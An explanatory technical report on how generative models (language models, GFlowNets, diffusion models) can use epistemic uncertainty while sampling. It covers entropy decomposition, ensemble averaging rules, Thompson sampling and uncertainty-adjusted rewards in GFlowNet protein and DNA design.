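# Generative models that use epistemic uncertainty while sampling

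## Epistemic uncertainty and the generative models discussed here

A generative model is a statistical model that produces new objects, such as sentences, images or molecules. Training gives it a probability distribution over possible outputs, and each run draws one of them, so the same request can produce different results. People often call these models uncertainty-aware because they work with probabilities. In *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) object that this label covers only the randomness of the generation process. It leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about whether the model learned the right distribution or, for a model trained to follow a score, whether the score was right. A small body of research tries to use epistemic uncertainty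 to change a model's output while it is being generated.

Output probabilities alone do not show how much of a model's uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose a language model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each as the next word. The training data may have contained thousands of similar questions whose answers split evenly, in which case more data would not change the probabilities. Or it may have contained no similar questions, so that 0.5 is an accident of the network's weights and more data could change it to any value.

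Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a pack of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52 if the pack is complete and standard. An unknown pack may have duplicates, jokers or missing cards, so quoting 1/52 for it assumes something about its contents that can only be learned by drawing cards. They also note that softmax outputs, the probabilities that a network computes from its raw scores, reflect relative confidence among the options and not true uncertainty. A network can therefore assign 95% probability to a wrong answer when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

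### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the standard definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the process that generates the data, and it would remain even if the right model were known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could in principle reduce it. In Bayesian terms it sits in the posterior p(w | D), a probability distribution over the network's weights w given the data D. A prediction that takes it into account averages over all the weights that the data leave plausible:

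p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

To put numbers on the two kinds, researchers mostly use Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the decomposition before criticising it:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

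Total entropy is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. Expected entropy is the average of the individual models' entropies. It represents aleatoric uncertainty, because fixing a single model removes all uncertainty about which model is right. Mutual information is total entropy minus expected entropy. It represents epistemic uncertainty, because it measures how much, on average, learning which model is right would reduce uncertainty about the output.

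Suppose two equally plausible language models predict whether a particular token (a word or piece of a word) comes next, one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic, because the models make fairly confident predictions of opposite outcomes. If both models instead give 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. Finding out which model is right would not reduce the uncertainty, because both make the same prediction.

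A sampler that draws from the average of 0.5 behaves the same way in both cases. So it matters how a sampler uses its models, not only that it has several.

With only one model, the expected entropy equals the total entropy, so the epistemic term is zero however much epistemic uncertainty there really is. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) states this for the case where all posterior samples collapse to a single point. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) says a learner that gives a single predictive distribution "pretends to have precise knowledge" of it.

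The decomposition has critics even where several models are available. Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra but dispute the interpretation. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for a yes-or-no outcome, the usual way to represent complete ignorance, the total uncertainty is 1 bit but the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. Ruling out all but two models, one giving yes a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, takes a good deal of knowledge, yet the mutual information is then 1 bit, the highest possible value. They also argue that the aleatoric estimate is unreliable because it averages over the learner's current beliefs, so errors in those beliefs make the estimate wrong too.

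Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric under one class of models and epistemic under another. For example, if a language model never receives the date, its spread over "who is the prime minister?" looks like noise, but a model that receives the date can learn most of that variation. For a sampler, mutual information is therefore safest to read as a useful measure of disagreement among the particular models somebody chose to compare, not as a full measure of ignorance.

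### How the three families of models generate

A language model writes text one token at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the sampler draws one token and appends it. This repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step, and the rule that assigns those probabilities is the model's policy. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that many wordings express the same meaning, so the spread of the token probabilities mixes uncertainty about phrasing with uncertainty about content. Disagreement between models has the same problem, since two models may differ sharply over "big" and "large" while agreeing on the content.

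A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, also builds its output step by step, but from a reward. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, introduced the method with drug design in mind. The network starts from an empty object and adds pieces, and a non-negative reward R(x) arrives only once the object x is finished. Ordinary reinforcement learning would home in on the single best molecule. A flow network aims to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward,

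p(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of R over all possible objects,

so that a molecule with reward 3 turns up three times as often as one with reward 1. The name comes from a picture of water in pipes. An amount Z enters at the empty object, divides among the possible actions, and leaves at the finished objects, R(x) at each. If inflow equals outflow at every partial object, then choosing each action in proportion to the flow through it gives exactly the desired distribution.

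GFlowNets represent generation as a flow network because the same molecule can be built in many orders. A method that treats every order as a separate branch of a tree would sample a molecule x with probability proportional to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of ways to build x and R(x) is its reward. Bengio and colleagues show that this can favour large molecules exponentially.

Most of the flow networks discussed later train with the trajectory balance loss, which Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed because earlier losses passed information about the reward too slowly along long sequences. For a trajectory τ that runs from the empty object s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to the finished object x, the loss is

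L(τ) = ( log ( Z · ∏ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) ) − log ( R(x) · ∏ P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ) ) )²

P_F is the policy that builds the object, P_B gives the probabilities of taking it apart again, and Z is a learned number. Training draws a trajectory, computes the loss and adjusts all three to reduce it. In text generation, each partial string has only one predecessor, so P_B is always 1 and drops out. For example, if two objects are each built in one step and have rewards 3 and 1, the policy gives them probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and Z = 4, then the terms for the higher-reward object are 4 × 0.75 = 3 and 3, so the loss is zero. If the policy gave that object a probability of only 0.5, the terms would be 2 and 3 and the loss would be about 0.16 (with natural logarithms). Whitammer and colleagues prove that when the loss is zero on every complete trajectory, the policy samples in proportion to the reward.

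The proof applies to whatever reward R is used in the formula, and in practice R is seldom the true reward. Bengio and colleagues have in mind a proxy, a model that predicts the results of laboratory tests from the few already done. A flow network can reach zero loss on a badly mistaken proxy, and it will then sample molecules exactly in proportion to the wrong rewards. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues observe that a standard flow network cannot represent the uncertainty it inherits from the proxy.

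Diffusion models, which produce most of today's synthetic images, work on the whole object at once. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, describe the usual recipe. Training takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε,

where ᾱₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as t grows, until practically only noise is left. A network learns to predict ε from xₜ and t. To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards, using the network's prediction at each step to make the image a little cleaner. In some samplers (DDIM is the common one) chance enters only through the starting noise, and in others, such as DDPM, every step adds fresh noise. A flow-matching model is a close relative whose network learns a velocity: for each point between noise and image, the direction and speed in which to move. The sampler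 starts from noise and follows the velocities. Despite the name it has nothing to do with flow networks, although the first loss for flow networks was, unhelpfully, also called flow matching.

Diffusion models predict noise or velocity rather than a distribution over tokens, so disagreement between networks is measured as the distance between their predictions, not with entropy. The total variance is the sum of the average of the networks' own variances, which is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means, which is the epistemic part. The two kinds of variety are also easy to separate in diffusion, because the noise and the weights can be changed independently. Changing only the noise produces the variety the model is meant to have, while any difference between images that comes from changing only to other plausible weights is epistemic.

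### Stand-ins for the posterior

All of this requires sets of plausible weights. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a large network's weights, so researchers approximate it.

An ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained from different random starting points. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of networks. Ensembles generally beat the alternatives in the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg review. The usual explanation is that networks with different starting points end up in separate regions of weight space that all fit the data, whereas methods that use less compute explore only one such region.

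Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training. If it is left on after training, each pass uses a slightly different network. This takes almost no extra work, but the resulting networks are similar to one another and tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data.

The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, wider in directions where the training loss is flatter. It needs no retraining. For large models, people often apply it only to the last layer, which treats the weights in all earlier layers as known.

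A low-rank adapter leaves a large model's weights frozen and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to some of its weight matrices. Training several adapters, or fitting a posterior to the adapter's weights alone, is feasible even for big language models. But the variants share the frozen base model and its mistakes. They may also differ too little from one another. Gillis and Trappenberg report a finding that the members of BatchEnsemble, an older design in which members differ by small low-rank changes to shared weights, behave almost like a single model. Low disagreement may therefore mean either that the data determine the answer or that the models are too similar to disagree.

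### Three points at which uncertainty can be used

Researchers can use an estimate of epistemic uncertainty in training, during sampling or after sampling. For training, Bengio and colleagues mention that a proxy that accounts for its own uncertainty could serve as the flow network's reward. The trained network then samples in the ordinary way, without further use of the uncertainty estimate.

Jazbec and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty only after sampling, so it doesn't affect how any image is generated. They generate 12,000 images with an unmodified diffusion model. For each image, they draw five other sets of weights from a last-layer Laplace approximation, generate an image from the same noise with each set, and use an image encoder to measure how much the results differ in meaning, because pixel differences turned out to be uninformative. They then keep the 10,000 images with the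 lowest uncertainty. This identifies poor images better than earlier uncertainty-based filters, and about as well as some scores that don't use uncertainty. Flagging a doubtful answer or declining to give one also counts as using uncertainty after sampling.

The rest of this report covers the use of epistemic uncertainty during sampling, where disagreement among the plausible models alters the next token, fragment or denoising step. A rough test for distinguishing this from related uses is whether, with the trained weights and random numbers held fixed, more disagreement would have changed the step just taken. Computing the uncertainty during sampling is not enough. BayesDiff, an earlier diffusion method that Jazbec and colleagues compare with their own, draws new weights at every denoising step, but in that comparison its estimate, like theirs, is used to filter finished images. Several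 attempts described later pass the test only in part and belong as much to training or to filtering.

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues made the explicit proposal in 2025. They had fitted a surrogate, a polynomial that takes little compute to evaluate and approximates how a flow network's policy shifts when its reward changes. In the first version of their paper, they suggested using such techniques inside the sampling procedure of flow networks, so that generation would take account of epistemic uncertainty, and adapting them to next-token prediction in language models. Anyone implementing this has to decide what the sampler should do at a step where its models disagree.

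## Three ways a sampler can use several plausible models

Suppose a sampler has several plausible models, with weights that add up to 1. Members of an ensemble usually get equal weights. With a posterior, a model's weight is the probability that it is the right one, given the data. The sampler has to produce one string y, made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, but the models give those tokens different probabilities. The sampler can combine the models in three main ways.

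Per-step averaging takes the weighted average of the models' next-token probabilities, draws a token from it, appends the token and repeats with the same weights. If wₖ is the weight of model k and pₖ its probabilities, a whole string has the probability

p(y) = ∏ₜ Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Per-sample commitment draws a single model before the first token, model k with probability wₖ, and uses it for the whole string. Over many strings this gives

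p(y) = Σₖ wₖ ∏ₜ pₖ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the product. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) call them token-level and sequence-level Bayesian model averaging. Both names come from the standard statistical method reviewed in *Bayesian model averaging* (2015).

Risk adjustment raises or lowers the probability of an output according to how much the models disagree about it. In text generation, the sampler can make a string's probability proportional to some function of the models' probabilities for it. If the function is the minimum, a low probability from one model is enough to make the string rare. For a flow network with an uncertain reward, a simple version replaces the reward of object x with

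R̃(x) = μ(x) + λσ(x),

where μ(x) is the mean of the plausible rewards for x and σ(x) is their standard deviation. A negative λ penalises disagreement and a positive λ favours it.

### A two-token example

Take two equally plausible models that write strings of two tokens, each token either "a" or "b". At each step model A gives "a" a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1, whatever came before. The rules then produce the four possible strings with these probabilities:

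| Rule | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample commitment | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Per-step averaging, fixed weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Risk adjustment by the minimum | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Risk adjustment by the maximum | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Under commitment, half of the strings come from model A, which produces "aa" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and half come from model B, which produces it with probability 0.01, so the overall probability of "aa" is 0.41. Under per-step averaging, the probability of "a" is 0.5 at both steps, so each of the four strings has probability 0.25.

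Either model alone produces a mixed string, "ab" or "ba", 18% of the time. The averaging sampler does so 50% of the time, so it behaves like neither model. The gap widens as strings get longer. Committing to one model produces ten "a"s in a row with a probability of about 0.17, compared with about 0.001 for per-step averaging. But both samplers produce "a" at any given position exactly half of the time, so no one could tell them apart from single tokens.

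These toy models exaggerate the effect because, unlike real language models, they ignore the text so far. Suppose one real model favours Lyon as somebody's birthplace and another favours Turin. Once the averaging sampler has written "Lyon", both models will probably give "France" a high probability as the country. Mixing does the most damage when the models disagree about several things and the text already written about one doesn't help predict the others.

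### Updating the weights along the prefix

Per-step averaging produces so many mixed strings because its weights stay at 0.5 after the first token. If that token was "a", it was nine times as likely to come from model A as from model B. Bayes' rule can take this into account:

weight of model k after a prefix = wₖ pₖ(prefix) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(prefix)

After "a", the weight of model A is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The probability of a second "a" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the string "aa" has probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, the same as under commitment. The two probabilities are equal for strings of any length. With updated weights, each next-token probability is a fraction whose numerator is the denominator of the following one, so multiplying them cancels everything except the weighted sum in the commitment formula.

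Malinin and Gales give this update in their account of the two kinds of averaging. In *TokUR*, a method for estimating uncertainty in mathematical reasoning, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) assume that the sampler draws new weights at every step, and they call the whole-sequence formula incompatible with token-by-token decoding. The two are compatible in principle, because a sampler can run all the models and apply the update to their weights after each token, or it can draw one model and keep it for the whole sequence. Keeping one model takes less compute because only that model has to run.

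The update to 0.9 only keeps the later tokens consistent with whichever model the earlier ones probably came from. It does not make model A more likely to be right, because the sampler wrote the "a" itself and the token is therefore not evidence about the world. The weights go back to 0.5 for the next string. Text that somebody else wrote can be evidence about the models, and so can a laboratory result for a finished molecule. Thompson sampling depends on results like the laboratory one, and it updates the posterior on the outcome of each trial before it draws the next model.

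### Why joint predictions matter

A marginal prediction is about one outcome, and a joint prediction is about several outcomes together. The two samplers in the example make the same marginal predictions but different joint predictions.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) show the same thing with a coin in *From Predictions to Decisions*. One agent believes the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. Another believes the coin either always lands heads (with probability 2/3) or always lands tails (with probability 1/3). Both agents give the next toss a 1/3 chance of tails, but the first gives ten tails in a row a chance of about 1 in 59,000, while the second still gives it 1/3.

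Joint predictions can also show whether a probability of 0.5 reflects epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with probability 0.5 each. If the drawing is ambiguous, one person's label does not change the prediction for the next person's. If the network merely lacks data about a drawing that everyone would label the same way, the first label determines the second. A conventional network multiplies marginal predictions to get joint ones, so it in effect treats every drawing as ambiguous. Per-step averaging with fixed weights makes the same mistake with tokens, because it treats uncertainty about which model is right as new noise at each step.

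Wen and colleagues also give a case in which good marginal predictions lead to a bad choice. A service recommends two of four films to a new user and wants the user to like at least one. The user is equally likely to be one of two types. One type is almost certain to like the first film and dislike the second, and the other type is almost certain to do the reverse, so the user has a 50% chance of liking each of these films. The third and fourth films each have a 62% chance. A service that ranks films one at a time picks the third and fourth, and a user of either type then has a more than 10% chance of liking neither. If the service recommends the first and second instead, the user is almost certain to like one of them.

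Osband and colleagues prove more generally that a system can make nearly perfect marginal predictions and still choose no better than at random in some decision problems. They also prove that sufficiently good joint predictions lead to nearly optimal choices in any decision problem of the kind they define. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) is a benchmark that scores methods on both single predictions and joint predictions for groups of ten. Clear differences between the methods appeared on the joint predictions.

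A finished answer or molecule is the joint outcome of many steps, so a sampler can have the right average at every step and still produce the wrong mixture of finished objects. Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, apply this argument to flow networks and use it to choose training trajectories.

### The case for averaging at every step

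Some evidence favors per-step averaging. Malinin and Gales compared it with sequence-level averaging on ensembles of ten translation models and six speech-recognition models, and per-step averaging was slightly better on every task. On English-to-German translation it scored 30.1 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), against 29.9 for sequence-level averaging and 28.8 for a single model. On the harder speech test it got 11.3% of words wrong, against 12.6% for sequence-level averaging and 14.7% for a single model. But these systems used beam search, which looks for one high-probability string instead of drawing strings at random. Malinin and Gales suspect that per-step averaging suits beam search because the search also makes its decisions token by token. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the mixture of strings that a random sampler would produce.

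A more basic objection to commitment is that it assumes one of the models is right. In the two-token example, suppose that "a" and "b" are equally likely at every step. Then the 0.25 from per-step averaging is correct, and model A, model B and commitment are all wrong. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) makes a related criticism of Bayesian model averaging in general, which assumes that exactly one of the candidate models produced the data. With enough data, the method therefore puts nearly all the weight on a single model, even when several predict about equally well. Its predictions are often worse than those of other ways to combine models.

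The example shows that commitment follows from the posterior, but the posterior may be wrong, so commitment may not always be better. An ensemble of five networks is a crude posterior, and probably none of the five is exactly right.

### Risk adjustment over whole strings

Commitment also cannot make the outputs more accurate than the best model's. If one model answers 60% of questions correctly and another 70%, choosing between them at random gives 65%. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that the same limit applies to any weighted average of string probabilities.

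Rules that favour answers the models agree on can do better. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and put the other 0.5 on different wrong answers. Multiplying their probabilities removes both wrong answers and leaves only the correct one. This works only because the models make different mistakes. If both put 0.5 on the same wrong answer, the error rate stays at 50%.

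Chan and colleagues place these rules in one family, the generalised means:

p(y) ∝ ( Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y)^τ )^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary average, which is the same distribution as commitment. As τ approaches 0 it becomes the product of the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of that model's weight. As τ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum, and as τ goes to plus infinity it becomes the maximum. A string keeps some probability only if it has nonzero probability under every model when τ is zero or below, but nonzero probability under one model is enough when τ is above zero.

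The two-token example shows that favouring agreement can make a sampler likely to produce strings to which both models assign low probability. Under the minimum, the mixed strings "ab" and "ba" get 0.45 each, because both models give them 0.09, while "aa" and "bb" each have one model that gives them only 0.01.

A sampler that writes one token at a time has trouble following these rules exactly, because they apply to finished strings. Chan and colleagues showed this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by looking for completions that were probable under both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". One sampler multiplied the two prompts' next-token probabilities at each step and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Compared with the product for whole strings, it gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", because a bland word such as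 "a" is a likely next token under either prompt. As a check, they scored the same 200 completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-string product and 0.090 with the step-by-step version.

They address this with sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps several partial strings at once, ten in most of their experiments, and extends each one token at a time. Each partial string has a weight that corrects for the difference between the step-by-step probabilities and the whole-string target. When the weights become too uneven, the method replaces low-weight strings with copies of high-weight ones. The result is approximate with ten strings and approaches the exact distribution as the number of strings grows.

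They tested the method on database queries, school mathematics, word sorting, multiple-choice questions and structured documents, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each test combined either two prompts for one model or two different models. The combinations generally beat the better of their two members, except on the multiple-choice questions. Rules that favour agreement beat averaging, and the minimum did best overall. These results are good evidence that agreement between models can make text more accurate, but weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty, because two prompts or two companies' models are not draws from a posterior. Their disagreement may come mostly from wording or training style rather than a lack of data.

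### An uncertain reward

When a flow network's reward is uncertain, there is also a choice between combining the plausible rewards and combining the policies that follow from them. Suppose the network produces one of two objects, x or y, and two cases are equally likely. The rewards are 9 for x and 1 for y in the first case, and 1 for each in the second.

Sampling by expected reward uses rewards of 5 for x and 1 for y, so it produces x with probability 5/6, or about 0.83. Averaging the policies gives 0.70, because a network trained on the first set of rewards produces x with probability 0.9 and one trained on the second produces it with probability 0.5. Commitment also gives 0.70, since there is only one step. Sampling by the worst case uses a reward of 1 for both objects, so it produces x with probability 0.50.

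Each of these numbers is correct for a different purpose. Expected reward suits someone who wants to produce objects in proportion to the reward each will bring on average. The average policy suits someone who wants to know what a network trained on the right reward would produce. Given what is known, there is a 70% chance that it would produce x. The worst case suits someone who wants to know how much reward each object is guaranteed to have.

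Expected reward and the average policy differ because expected reward depends on the scale of the rewards. The first set of rewards adds up to 10 and the second to 2, so sampling by expected reward is the same as averaging the policies with weights of 10 and 2. If the second set changes from 1 and 1 to 100 and 100, its policy stays at 0.5 and the average policy still gives x a probability of 0.70, but expected reward now gives x only 0.52. Giving more weight to the set with larger rewards is reasonable if the reward is a physical quantity, such as how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. If the rewards are scores from separately trained networks, their scales may be arbitrary, and one network would then get more weight for no meaningful reason.

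In the original example, object x is at least as good as y under both sets of rewards, so a cautious person would lose nothing by always choosing x. Worst-case sampling also fails to account for this, because it takes the minimum reward for each object separately, without comparing the objects under the same set of rewards.

### Seeking and avoiding uncertainty

The same disagreement can be a reason to produce an object or to avoid it. Suppose y's reward is known to be 4, while x's is still either 9 or 1. Someone who can test objects and learn from the results should want to see x, because testing x would reveal its reward, while testing y would add no information. With λ = 1 in the formula for R̃, the sampler uses 9 as x's reward and produces x 69% of the time. Someone who needs a dependable object now may prefer y. With λ = −1, the sampler uses 1 as x's reward and produces x only 20% of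 the time.

Most of the theory of seeking uncertainty comes from the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and a problem in medical trials, draws a plausible set of average rewards from the posterior, takes the action that is best under that draw, observes the result and updates the posterior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, writes the probability of choosing action a as

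pₐ = ∫ 1[ a is the best action under θ ] p(θ | history) dθ,

where θ stands for the unknown rewards and the bracket counts as 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Each action's probability is thus the probability that it is the best one. A generative version usually draws an output from the chosen model, without looking for the best output under it. *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (2023), for example, draws one policy for each whole trajectory.

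*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. A learner has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 five times, with 2 successes. A greedy learner chooses action 1 forever. Thompson sampling chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Actions 2 and 3 have the same success rate so far, but action 2 is almost certainly worse than action 1, while action 3 could still be better.

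A rule based on confidence bounds ranks actions by the upper or lower end of each action's range of plausible success rates. If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, the range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 0.57 to 0.63 for action 1, 0.37 to 0.43 for action 2 and 0.08 to 0.78 for action 3. Action 3 ranks first by the upper ends, which suit a learner, and last by the lower ends, which suit someone who needs a dependable result.

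Neither approach determines how much uncertainty to seek. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound methods do not derive from standard optimisation principles such as dynamic programming. Someone has to choose λ in the formula for R̃. A penalty is not always needed for a single final output. If the loss from a bad object is no greater than the gain from a good one, expected reward is already the right objective. The penalty makes sense when failures are especially harmful, or when the sampler favours objects that score highly on an unreliable proxy and so tends to pick ones that the proxy overrates.

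Seeking uncertainty also differs from adding randomness. A learner that sometimes picks an action at random tries actions 2 and 3 equally often, and its trials of action 2 are almost all wasted. Raising a language model's temperature has a similar drawback. It flattens the token probabilities, which makes unlikely tokens more common whether or not the plausible models disagree about them.

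## Flow networks trained on rewards adjusted for uncertainty

A flow network samples in proportion to its training reward, so the simplest way to make its samples depend on epistemic uncertainty is to include the uncertainty in that reward. The training loss stays the same, and sampling takes no extra computation. Bengio and colleagues suggested this, and *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) tested it on proteins and DNA.

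Suppose a network can produce only two objects, x and y, and is trained on the adjusted reward R̃ = μ + λσ from the previous section. An ensemble of proxies predicts a mean reward of 0.6 for x with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a mean of 0.5 for y with a standard deviation of 0.3. With λ = 0, the proxies' disagreement has no effect, and the network produces x 55% of the time (0.6/1.1). With λ = 1, the rewards become 0.7 and 0.8, and x's share falls to 47%. With λ = −1, they become 0.5 and 0.2, and x's share rises to 71%.

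These shifts are modest, but researchers often raise the reward to a power so that the network samples high-reward objects more often, and this also strengthens the effect of the adjustment. If they cube the reward, x's share is 63% at λ = 0, 40% at λ = 1 and 94% at λ = −1. A large penalty can also make the adjusted reward negative, but a flow network needs non-negative rewards. At λ = −2, for example, y's reward would be −0.1, so researchers would have to choose a small positive number to replace it.

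The adjustment applies to finished objects, but it changes the probabilities at every step. If each object can be built in only one order, as with text, the flow through a partial object is the sum of the adjusted rewards of all the finished objects it could become. Suppose the predicted rewards of strings that begin with "a" add up to 3 and their standard deviations add up to 1, while for strings that begin with "b" the sums are 2 and 3. With λ = 0, the network starts with "b" 40% of the time. With λ = 1, the flows are 4 and 5, so it starts with "b" 56% of the time.

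### A loop for designing proteins and DNA

Jain and colleagues were motivated by drug discovery, where each stage of testing is more expensive than the last. For an antibiotic, they estimate roughly a million candidates in computer screening, a thousand in cell experiments, ten in mice and one in human trials. The early tests are imperfect, and similar candidates tend to fail the later ones together. A varied batch is therefore more useful than many versions of the top scorer, which is the reason to use a flow network instead of a method that maximises the reward.

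Their procedure, GFlowNet-AL (for active learning), runs in rounds:

1. Fit a proxy to all the sequences measured so far. For any sequence it gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ.
2. Combine μ and σ into one number with an acquisition function, a rule for how much a candidate is worth measuring.
3. Train the flow network with that number as its reward.
4. Sample a batch of sequences from the trained network.
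5. Measure the batch, add the results to the data and start again.

In the main experiments, the proxy is an ensemble of five networks, and the acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, μ + λσ, with λ = 0.1. The result is then cubed. The alternative tested, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a candidate would beat a reference score, such as the best so far, counting any shortfall as zero. It also rises with σ, because a wider spread leaves more room for a large gain.

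Half of the flow network's training trajectories come from sequences that have already been measured, rather than from the network's own samples. In each round, the network generates five times as many candidates as needed and the procedure keeps those with the best proxy scores, so some of the selection happens after sampling.

The GFlowNet-AL loop was tested on three tasks without laboratory experiments. Only one task, designing antimicrobial peptides (short proteins that kill bacteria), had several rounds. It started from 3,219 peptides known to work and 4,611 known not to, and ran for ten rounds of 1,000 candidates each. A classifier trained on separate data scored the candidates. GFlowNet-AL's best 100 peptides had an average score of 0.932, compared with 0.868 for a plain flow network that used neither uncertainty nor the existing measurements. DynaPPO, a reinforcement-learning method,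 scored slightly higher at 0.938, but its peptides were much more alike, with an average distance between them of 12.1, compared with 22.3 for GFlowNet-AL.

The second task was to design eight-letter DNA sequences that bind to a human protein. GFlowNet-AL scored 0.84, and the best competing method scored 0.74. The true score of every possible sequence is known for this task, so the evaluation is exact.

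On the third task, fluorescent proteins of 237 amino acids, GFlowNet-AL scores only 0.05 in the corrected version of the paper, while COMs, a method that searches near known sequences, scores 0.83. Jain and colleagues explain that the data consist of mutations of a single protein, so a proxy trained on part of them can predict high fluorescence for sequences that have none. The flow network then samples those sequences. A bonus for uncertainty does not protect against this, because an ensemble's predictions tend to differ most for sequences unlike the measured ones, where false predictions of high fluorescence are also likely.

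The DNA and fluorescence tasks also ran for a single round, so the usual reason for an uncertainty bonus, gathering results to learn from in later rounds, did not apply.

### How much the uncertainty contributed

Jain and colleagues repeated the peptide task with three proxies to isolate the effect of σ: the ensemble, dropout with 25 passes per sequence, and a single network without uncertainty. Diversity is the average distance between the best 100 peptides, and novelty is the average distance from each of them to the nearest peptide in the starting data.

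| Proxy | Acquisition function | Score | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Confidence bound | 0.932 | 22.3 | 28.4 |
| Ensemble | Expected improvement | 0.928 | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Dropout | Confidence bound | 0.921 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Dropout | Expected improvement | 0.917 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| Single network | None | 0.909 | 16.4 | 17.2 |

The choice of uncertainty estimate matters more than the choice of acquisition function, which makes little difference. The ensemble scores only slightly higher, but its peptides are clearly more varied and further from the known ones. Training on measured sequences raises the plain flow network's score from 0.868 to 0.909, and using uncertainty raises it further to 0.932, so the measured sequences account for more of the total gain.

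The scores are nearly equal on the DNA task. The ensemble scored 0.84, with a spread of 0.05 between runs, while dropout and the single network both scored 0.81. For the fluorescent protein, the appendix still lists scores around 0.8, which conflict with the corrected score of 0.05, so that part of the comparison can't be used.

Even the peptide result doesn't show that the σ term caused the improvement, much of which could come from a better μ. Replacing one network with five adds an uncertainty estimate, but it also improves μ, since the average of five networks usually predicts better than one. The fair comparison would be the same ensemble with λ = 0, which the table doesn't include. The bonus is also very small at λ = 0.1. In the example of x and y with cubed rewards, it only lowers x's share from 63% to 60%.

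Some researchers leave out the proxy's uncertainty and rely on proportional sampling alone to limit the damage from its errors. Serruya and Katz (2026), in *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks*, trained a flow network to generate twelve-month paths of six market variables that end in a crash. The reward was the fall in the S&P 500 share index that a small neural network predicted. On two of the three historical crises, this predictor did worse than always guessing the average. Serruya and Katz argue that a flow network tolerates such errors because it spreads its samples over many predicted crashes, so no single error dominates, whereas a method that maximises reward concentrates its samples on the errors.

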